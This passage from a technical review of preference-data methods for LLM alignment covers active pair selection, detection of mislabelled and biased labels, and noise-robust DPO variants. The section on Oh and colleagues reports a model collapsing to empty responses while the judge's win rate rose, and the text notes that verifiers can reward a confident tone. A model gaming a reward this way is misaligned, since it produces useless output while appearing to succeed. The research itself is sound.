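V is the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs already selected. A pair therefore scores highly if its gradient points in a direction that earlier pairs did not cover. The method updates V after every pick, which makes it less likely to pick near-copies in the same batch. The theory behind the score applies to very wide, fully connected networks, though Lin, Verma and colleagues argue that it extends to transformers.

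They also scale the gradients to a length of 1, so that response length doesn't influence the choice. They explain this step inconsistently, saying in one place that longer texts have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones. Scaling improved the results on long answers to questions and made little difference on summaries.

Lin, Verma and colleagues tested ActiveDPO, an active learning method, on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they generated 3,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts and labelled 50 of the pairs. ActiveDPO generally gave higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier active methods, although the methods ended with similar rewards in one test. The rewards came from the same reward model that supplied the labels, and were measured on only 100 prompts per task. The researchers expect the differences between methods to shrink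 with larger models and very noisy data.

### Pairs whose sign is still uncertain

D-optimal design can spend labels on questions that are already settled. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, look instead for pairs where the developer doesn't yet know which response is better. For every pair, they compute a confidence interval for the reward gap, and define the remaining uncertainty as the interval's half-width minus the absolute value of the estimated gap. For example:

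| Pair | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 (settled) |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on the width of the interval would choose pair A for labeling, even though its first response is almost certainly better. Uncertainty sampling would choose pair C, whose estimated gap is closest to zero but already quite precise. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule chooses pair B.

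The greedy rule can provably need far fewer labels than a rule based on width. Suppose a reward model has d independent parameters, one with a small true value ε and the others equal to 1. The width rule keeps labelling all the directions equally and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy directions once they are settled, and needs about d + 1/ε². If d is 100 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

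In the theory, success means getting the sign right for every pair, however small the gap. By the calculation above, a pair with a gap of 0.01 would need about 160,000 labels. An exact tie would never be settled, so the proofs assume there are no ties. They also assume the developer can ask about the same pair repeatedly and get an independent answer each time.

In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun used a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept a small Gemma model frozen and trained only a linear reward function on top. They used 50 labels per round and repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of the data. Their greedy rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly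 and nearly caught up.

They also used the reward functions to choose the best of eight responses that a Qwen model generated for each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the choices. At all three label budgets, the results favoured the greedy rule over every baseline, but the lead over D-optimal design was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

This is good evidence that the rule trains better reward functions. But no language model was trained using them, and Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the final language model.

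### Better reward models and better policies

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy. It may have improved only on near-ties, where a wrong choice matters little, or on responses that the language model would never write. DPO also trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, and a near-tie may be a poor training example even if the developer can learn something about annotators' tastes from it.

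*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training both a reward model and a DPO model on each selected dataset. 30 language models each wrote a response to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model with uncertainty estimates predicted the quality of each response, and a selection rule picked two responses for each prompt for a large language model to judge. This reward model then learned from the new labels before the next batch.

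The table shows improvements over the starting 8-billion-parameter model, in percentage points. The DPO column is an average over four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for DPO or 2 points for reward models.

| Rule | Pair selected | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
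| Random | any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two responses that might each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | one response that might be the best, one that might be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | the best and worst after judging all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
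| DeltaQwen | a large Qwen model's response over a small one's, with no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison produced a reward model at least as good as random selection did, but clearly worse DPO results. DeltaQwen produced the best DPO results and the worst reward model. So at least in this test, how informative a pair was depended on which kind of model was learning from it.

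*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) found that its best method, which used double Thompson sampling, needed far fewer queries than passive data collection. But Melikidze and colleagues later found that double Thompson sampling often paired two strong answers, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

With the two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. But the DeltaQwen result suggests that most of this gain comes from the quality gap and not from the selection rule learning from the labels. The active rules do have other advantages. They also work for reward models, and DeltaQwen did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. The active rules also need judgements of only two responses per prompt to find wide gaps, while MaxMin needs judgements of all 30.

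These results agree with most of the evidence on labelled data, which favoured large external margins.

### Active Preference Learning

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early active method for DPO. It first selects the prompts with the highest predictive entropy. It then takes the pairs of responses to those prompts and selects the ones with the largest absolute implicit margins.

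Entropy here is that of the model's responses, not of the label. It is the average of −log π(y | x) over several sampled responses, so it is high when the model might answer in many different ways. It is also higher for longer responses, because each token adds to −log π(y | x). A request for a poem will usually have high entropy even if the model can already predict which poems people prefer.

The second stage chooses pairs with large margins, the opposite of near-ties. Muldrew and colleagues argue that these pairs are valuable when the model turns out to be wrong, because their weight in the DPO gradient is then near 1. But the weight is near 0 when the model is right. If the model is right on 80% of pairs with a margin of 4, their average weight is only 0.21, compared with 0.5 for a pair with a margin of 0. Muldrew and colleagues also restart from the original model after each round, which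 resets every margin to 0 and every weight to 0.5. The gradient argument therefore doesn't explain why the rule should help.

Active learning helped in the experiments, which used two models with about 0.8 billion parameters and nine seeds. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against human-written summaries for summarisation.

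| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Positive film reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Choosing by entropy alone was hardly better than choosing at random. Choosing by margin usually helped. On film reviews, it reached 82% with 256 labels, close to the 84% that random selection reached with 512. In the first round, with 128 labels, no method was clearly better than the others because the model had not yet learned any preferences.

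### The same method with newer models

Oh and colleagues tested this two-stage method in online DPO with Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions (UltraFeedback). Labels came from a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one built for safety (Beaver) or a version of GPT-5. They used the same model that supplied the labels to judge the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO. To check general ability, they averaged accuracy over seven standard benchmarks. Every run had 625 steps, and they ran each setting with three seeds.

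Active selection gave no consistent gain. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, though many of the differences are within the noise. With GPT-5 judges, random selection was ahead in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 points. The table shows six of the 27, with win rates in per cent and changes in general ability in percentage points.

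| Task and judge | Model | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | Ability: random | Ability: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 | 72.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
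| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.6 | −9.4 |

The second row shows how a win rate can mislead. Both versions of Qwen3-1.7B beat the starting model almost every time according to DeBERTa, yet both had lost general ability. In an extreme case, the average response from Gemma-2B shrank from 206 characters to 4 within 300 steps of training with Beaver. By step 500, the win rate was above 70% even though all 16 sampled responses were empty.

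Active selection seemed to prevent some of these collapses. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of ability with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa under random selection, but almost nothing under active selection. Results varied so much between seeds that the Beaver figure could come from one collapsed run out of three. Active selection did not always help. On UltraFeedback with Skywork, Gemma-2B lost over 9 points under either method, and Llama-3.2-3B lost over 9 points with DeBERTa only under active selection. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points six times with random selection and three times with active selection, which is weak evidence of a benefit.

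Active selection also took about 20 times as long. One cycle of collecting labels and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection.

Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from a capable current model are already informative enough for a random sample to work well. Their results can't show that active learning fails in general, because they tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and no methods that select for variety, such as ActiveDPO. They also used around 10,000 examples per task. Muldrew and colleagues found gains from active learning with fewer than 1,000 labels, and such gains can disappear as more labels are added.

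### When does selection seem to pay?

Active selection seems more likely to beat random selection when the label budget is small and the model has room to improve. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) trained two models on reasoning problems, with 300 labels in each of four rounds. GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, supplied the labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent after 1,200 labels for random selection and for a rule that combines high entropy with low confidence about which response is better. Xu and colleagues credit this rule to Muldrew and colleagues, whose own method favours high confidence.

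| Model | Problems | Before training | Random | Entropy and low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K (school maths) | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama3-8B | MATH (competition maths) | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B | WebInstruct (physics) | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 |

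The active rule did better than random choice in five of six cases. Its lead was about one point where Qwen already solved most of the problems and eight points where Qwen solved about a third. Low initial accuracy did not guarantee a large lead, since the active rule hardly helped Llama on MATH.

CoAct itself reached 43.6% on GSM8K with Llama. It sends annotators problems on which the model's answers vary, and some on which the answers are consistent but likely to be wrong. But it did this well mostly because it also adds pairs that the model labels itself, with its most common answer as chosen, and writes new problems. Without these additions, accuracy was 36.4%, lower than with the simpler active rule.

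The largest reported saving also comes from several changes at once. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary reinforcement learning with 200,000. Its method chooses comparisons using uncertainty estimates, but it also updates both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive and adds a small bonus to every reward, so the comparison with ordinary training doesn't show how much of the tenfold saving comes from choosing better pairs.

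The variety of the candidate responses may matter even more than the budget. Melikidze and colleagues had responses from 30 models of very different quality, so a good rule could find a pair with a wide gap in quality for most prompts. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, all the candidates came from the model in training and were probably much closer in quality, so even a good rule would find only smaller gaps. No one has yet tested this explanation by running the same rules on both kinds of pool.

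Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the additional 172 seconds per cycle that Oh and colleagues measured cost about 14 cents. That would be worth paying to save even one expert label per cycle, but not when another model can label pairs for a fraction of a cent.

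## How can a hard pair be told from a mislabelled one?

Developers can't reliably tell a hard pair from a mislabelled one by loss and gradient norm alone, so they need further information, such as a second annotator's label, a trusted validation set or scores from other models. On preference data, current detectors can find groups of pairs in which wrong labels are unusually common, but about half or more of the pairs they flag have labels that are right or at least defensible.

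### Four reasons a model disagrees with a label

- **Random flip.** The annotator knows that Paris is the capital of France but clicks on "Lyon" by accident.
- **Real disagreement.** One teacher prefers a short explanation of photosynthesis and another prefers a detailed one. Both labels record what the annotator meant.
- **Systematic bias.** Annotators tend to choose longer or more flattering responses even when they are worse. The error follows a pattern, so a model can learn it.
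- **A hard pair.** The label is right, but the model has not learned the skill it depends on, such as spotting a subtle flaw in a proof.

Some pairs fit none of these descriptions. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examined part of Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and identified six sources of unreliable feedback. For example, both responses may give harmful advice, or the better response may depend on facts about the user that the prompt leaves out, and swapping the label fixes neither problem.

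The table shows how each kind of pair scores partway through training. "Measured" entries come from experiments, and "inferred" ones follow from the formulas in earlier sections.

| Cause | Loss | Gradient norm | Reducible loss | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip | high on images, at most slightly high on summaries (measured) | high on images, about average on text (measured) | low on images (measured) | negative (inferred) |
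| Real disagreement | stays near 0.69 if annotators split evenly (inferred) | moderate (inferred) | near zero (inferred) | near zero on average (inferred) |
| Systematic bias | slightly high (measured) | slightly high (inferred) | negative if the held-out labels lack the bias, positive if they share it (inferred) | negative if the validation labels lack the bias, positive if they share it (measured) |
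| Hard but correct | high (inferred) | high (inferred) | positive if the held-out model has learned the skill, near zero if not (inferred) | positive if the skill helps on the validation set (inferred) |

Only five of the 16 entries are measured, mostly with labels that researchers changed on purpose.

### How much can one label reveal?

Even a detector that knew the true reward gap between two responses, called the margin, would sometimes misjudge whether their label was flipped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that if half of all labels are flipped, the lowest possible error rate for a pair with margin m is 1/(1 + e^|m|). This rate is 2% at a margin of 4, 12% at 2 and 45% at 0.2. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of roughly log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

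When fewer labels are flipped, a surprising label often reflects the annotator's real preference. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random and a label favours the worse response. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the label was flipped is 86% at a margin of 4, 45% at 2 and only 12% at 0.2.

Collecting more labels can help tell a hard pair from a mislabelled one. If a question has a clear answer and each annotator makes random errors 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong only about 3% of the time. If annotators are truly split 60 to 40, extra labels will reveal the split. They won't expose a bias that all the annotators share, because the new labels will repeat the same error.

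### Using influence to find biased labels

Finding a shared bias requires some data without it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. In one version of the data, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour the response that two language models rated as more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with the user more.

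They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each version and computed each training pair's influence on a targeted validation set. The length set had 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, and the sycophancy set had 171 pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic.

The next table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random flipped pair as more suspicious than a random unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

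| Detection method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Low confidence ranks pairs in the same order as loss, so loss was only a little better than guessing. The last two methods look for outliers by measuring how far a pair's activations inside the model are from those of the validation pairs. They used the same validation data as influence, so that data alone does not explain why influence did better.

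GPT-4o gave each pair a single verdict instead of a score. At the same rate of false alarms, the detection rate using influence was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's for length bias and 14.8% higher for sycophancy.

An AUC of 0.8 still means many false alarms when few labels are wrong. To catch 80% of the length-biased flips, the detector also had to flag 34% of the other pairs. It flagged about 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 unflipped ones, so only one flagged pair in seven was flipped.

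Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original labels. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the labels. In the length test, they disagreed with 47 of the suspicious labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 pairs ties. For the random pairs, they disagreed with 13 labels, agreed with 69 and called 18 pairs ties. In the sycophancy test, they disagreed with 55 of the suspicious labels and 33 of the random ones. Some of these disagreements may reflect taste, but the gap between suspicious and random pairs is large.

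### Why the validation set decides which bias is found

If the chosen response in every validation pair is the shorter one, training pairs that favour longer responses tend to get negative influence, whether or not their labels are right.

Min and colleagues showed this with validation pairs in which the chosen response was longer. The AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Flipping the new ranking would give 0.798, so the new validation set almost exactly reversed the original ranking. The method was therefore detecting a preference for length, which often coincided with wrong labels in this data. A developer has to suspect a bias before building a validation set that can expose it.

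The set can be small, since about 50 pairs were enough, but it should resemble the training data. With concise pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.620.

When Min and colleagues corrected suspicious labels by swapping the 9.84% with the most harmful influence, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on validation pairs that favour short responses, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on those that favour long ones. Across both sets combined, accuracy rose only from 47.1% to 49.3%, which is no better than guessing. The reward model trained on the original labels did no better, at 49.0%. So in the length test, the correction mostly replaced one preference with another. In the sycophancy test, combined accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, though on only 321 pairs.

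Influence can also help correct an annotator's criteria instead of individual labels. In a simulation, Min and colleagues gave an annotator the wrong weights for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used influence on 432 expert-labelled pairs to adjust the weights, which raised agreement with the expert by 15.8 points, from about 73%. Real annotators could not change their criteria so precisely.

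### Looking for errors during training

Other methods use the model's predictions and gradients during training to find wrong labels. They gave poor results in an early test on text, reported in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (Anand, Tan and Minakova, 2023). The researchers randomised between 5% and 30% of the labels in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and fine-tuned a small BERT model.

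One of their scores, PVI, is the log-probability the model gives a label when it sees the sentences minus the log-probability it gives the label when it doesn't. A negative PVI means that reading the sentences made the label less likely, which should be a sign that the label is wrong, but only 6% of the wrong labels had a negative PVI.

With 30% label noise, the examples selected by PVI and two gradient-based scores were no more likely to be mislabelled than random examples. One of these scores, a version of TracIn, is essentially the squared norm of each example's gradient. The model may have memorised many of the wrong labels, which would make them hard to detect with any of the three scores. Dropping the hardest 5% to 10% of examples by PVI or TracIn still improved accuracy slightly, so a filter can help even if it finds wrong labels no better than chance.

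Detection works much better on images. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, randomised 30% of the labels in two image datasets and a synthetic one. They scored each example by EL2N and by how often a network went from classifying it correctly to misclassifying it. Both scores ranked most of the wrong labels near the top.

Keeping the highest-scoring examples therefore ruined accuracy, while dropping them first improved it. On the image datasets, dropping examples by EL2N score worked almost as well as using a filter given the list of wrong labels. With clean labels, the order of removal made little difference until much of the data was gone. So when the noise rate is unknown, dropping the highest-scoring examples is the safer choice, at least for datasets as redundant as these.

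Recent results on preference pairs fall between these extremes. Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Their method, RW-DPO, flags a pair and reduces its weight if its implicit margin is far below zero relative to the spread of all margins. After two epochs, it flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. Between a quarter and a half of the flagged pairs were flips, depending on the share of labels flipped.

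In a simulation with a simple reward formula, where only clear-cut pairs had their labels flipped, the same method caught 95% of the flips, and 91% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. The language model's margins are probably the main limitation, because they separate good and bad labels much less clearly than the simulation's margins do.

More training made the flags more accurate, but it also gives a model more chances to memorise bad labels. Liang and colleagues found that with 20% or 40% of labels flipped, DPO generally performed worse after the second and third epochs than after the first. Scoring pairs with a held-out model avoids this conflict.

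Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, instead change the loss so that pairs have little effect on training if the model gives their labels a very low probability. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a pair's gradient by a power of σ(m), the probability the model gives the label. If the power is 1, the pair's weight is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at both 4 and −4. The trained model can then be used to look for wrong labels without a clean validation set.

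The theory assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability. That is reasonable for "Lyon" but not for two nearly equal explanations of photosynthesis. The loss also ignores hard pairs on which the model is confidently wrong. Still, Fujisawa and colleagues report that removing the pairs the loss identified in Anthropic-HH improved results with several training methods.

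### Agreement between models

Several reward models are less likely to all misjudge a pair than one model is to misjudge it alone. If six reward models each misjudge 20% of pairs independently, at least four of them will be wrong about the same pair only 1.7% of the time. Real reward models often learn from similar data, so their errors overlap more than this.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. One method had the highest average reward on all four. It dropped a pair if more than half of six publicly available reward models preferred the rejected response, and it beat filtering by GPT-4o alone. They found that GPT-4o and the majority of the reward models disagreed mostly about pairs whose responses were similar in quality.

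Independent scores can also reveal unreliable labels. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared training on the 1% of UltraFeedback whose labels agreed most with such scores with training on the 1% whose labels agreed least. It concluded that low agreement tends to indicate poor annotation.

If most of the models get a question wrong, a majority vote will reject the correct label. For example, if four of the six models prefer the solution that adds 20% to the shirt's sale price, the committee will discard a pair that could have taught the right method. For mathematics and code, developers can check the answers directly before dropping a pair.

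### How much do wrong labels matter?

Several groups have flipped a growing share of labels at random and measured the damage. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) used ten seeds, and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measured accuracy at predicting preferences. The table gives results for ordinary DPO, in per cent.

| Test | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
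|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: win rate against DPO on unflipped UltraFeedback labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| *On Symmetric Losses*: win rate, Anthropic-HH | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| *On Symmetric Losses*: win rate, UltraFeedback | 60.3 | – | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| *Towards Robust Alignment*: preference accuracy | 63.6 | – | – | – | 55.2 |

Luo and colleagues found the largest losses, partly because their opponent was a strong one, the same model trained on unflipped labels.

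Random flips do limited damage when they are few because, like random errors in a validation set, they largely cancel out. If a share ε of labels is flipped, the gap between the two responses' vote shares is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. For a close comparison, restoring the lost precision takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern. Adding ten points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong.

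The true noise rates are higher than the table shows, because the original labels contain errors too. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that over 25% of the feedback in Anthropic-HH is inconsistent. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 40% would bring the share of wrong labels to 45%.

Whether a label is flipped in real data also depends on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated such flips and found that accuracy fell sharply for all the existing methods it tested, most of all for DPO and SimPO. Its own method, which learns to predict which pairs are likely to be flipped, held up best.

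### Reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a mislabelled pair is a wrong reward. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied rewards from language models, called verifiers, that decided whether a response met a list of criteria for a medical, legal or financial task. They screened 52 models, selected 12 as verifiers, and used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by GRPO. They used three stronger models to score the results, and measured how often each verifier agreed with those three.

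Agreement identified some very weak verifiers but did not reliably rank the rest. The following results are for an 8-billion-parameter model on the hard medical tasks. F1 measures agreement, with 1 being perfect.

| Verifier | Agreement (F1) | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B, judging its own answers | about 0.76 | lower than before training |
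| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | low, but higher than before training |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the standard about equally often, but training succeeded with one and failed with the other. A weak verifier could also harm one model but not another. Training with LFM2 24B left the 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its starting score.

The kind of error may matter more than the number of errors, although Plesner and colleagues did not test which errors caused the failures. Under GRPO, a verifier that scores every response to a prompt 0.2 too low has no effect on training, but one that always gives extra credit for a confident tone trains the model to sound confident.

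Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three stronger models. On average, training with Gemma 4 26B achieved 95% of the improvement from the best verifier. However, Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results. They also never trained a model with the three strongest judges, so more accurate rewards might still have helped.

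### Dropping, relabelling or down-weighting

The best treatment of flagged pairs depends on what share of their labels is wrong. If that share is w and the pairs are otherwise equally informative, the ideal weight is roughly proportional to 1 − 2w. This expression equals 0.4 when 30% of the labels are wrong, 0 when half are wrong and −0.6 when 80% are wrong. A negative weight means swapping the label, which helps only if most of the labels are wrong, as with the flipping test in Selective DPO.

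By this measure, current detectors rarely justify swapping labels. If Min and colleagues had swapped the labels of their 100 most suspicious pairs for length bias, they would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38.

In Yeh and Li's comparison, dropping suspect pairs gave a higher average reward than swapping their labels in 16 of 20 cases. The table shows the average reward when the committee of six reward models chose the pairs.

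| Dataset | No cleaning | Dropped | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li suggest that poor prompts are the reason. They read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs, and many had prompts such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Dropping these pairs removes the poor prompts, which swapping the labels would leave in place.

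One result suggests that the scores vary a lot between runs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward was 3.27 after dropping only the pairs that all six reward models rejected. It was much higher with no cleaning, and also after dropping the larger set chosen by majority vote.

Some methods correct for noise without identifying the wrong labels. If the flip rate ε is known, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces a pair's loss L(m) with [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)]/(1 − 2ε). The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. It raised DPO's win rate from 34.5% to 40.0% at 30% noise in the tests by Luo and colleagues. It did no better than DPO in *On Symmetric Losses*.

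Down-weighting did best in the tests by Luo and colleagues. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO won 55.1% of comparisons against DPO trained on unflipped labels, and PLC-DPO won 54.0%. Both methods may work partly by preventing extreme margins, which can help whether or not the labels are wrong. Both also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. PLC-DPO gives part of each pair's weight to the reversed label, but in the final model it gave flipped pairs no more of this correction than other pairs, so better detection may not explain these results.

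### When the minority is not wrong

Removing labels that most annotators or models disagree with can also remove legitimate preferences. Suppose 1,000 pairs compare a brief answer with a detailed one, and 20% of annotators prefer the brief one. A model that fits these labels gives the detailed answer an 80% probability of being preferred, a margin of 1.4. If a filter drops the 200 minority labels, the remaining data is unanimous, so training keeps pushing the margin up and the model learns that nobody wants brief answers.

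Asking annotators for reasons can help separate errors from valid differences. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators explained their labels on a sentence-comparison task and later judged whether each explanation supported its label. Labels with a valid reason counted as real variation and the rest as errors. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at finding the errors but did worse than people.

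Developers can also record who gave each label. If the same annotators repeatedly choose the brief answer, they probably have a consistent preference. Developers can then train the model to give brief answers to users who want them, which would be impossible if a filter had already removed those labels.
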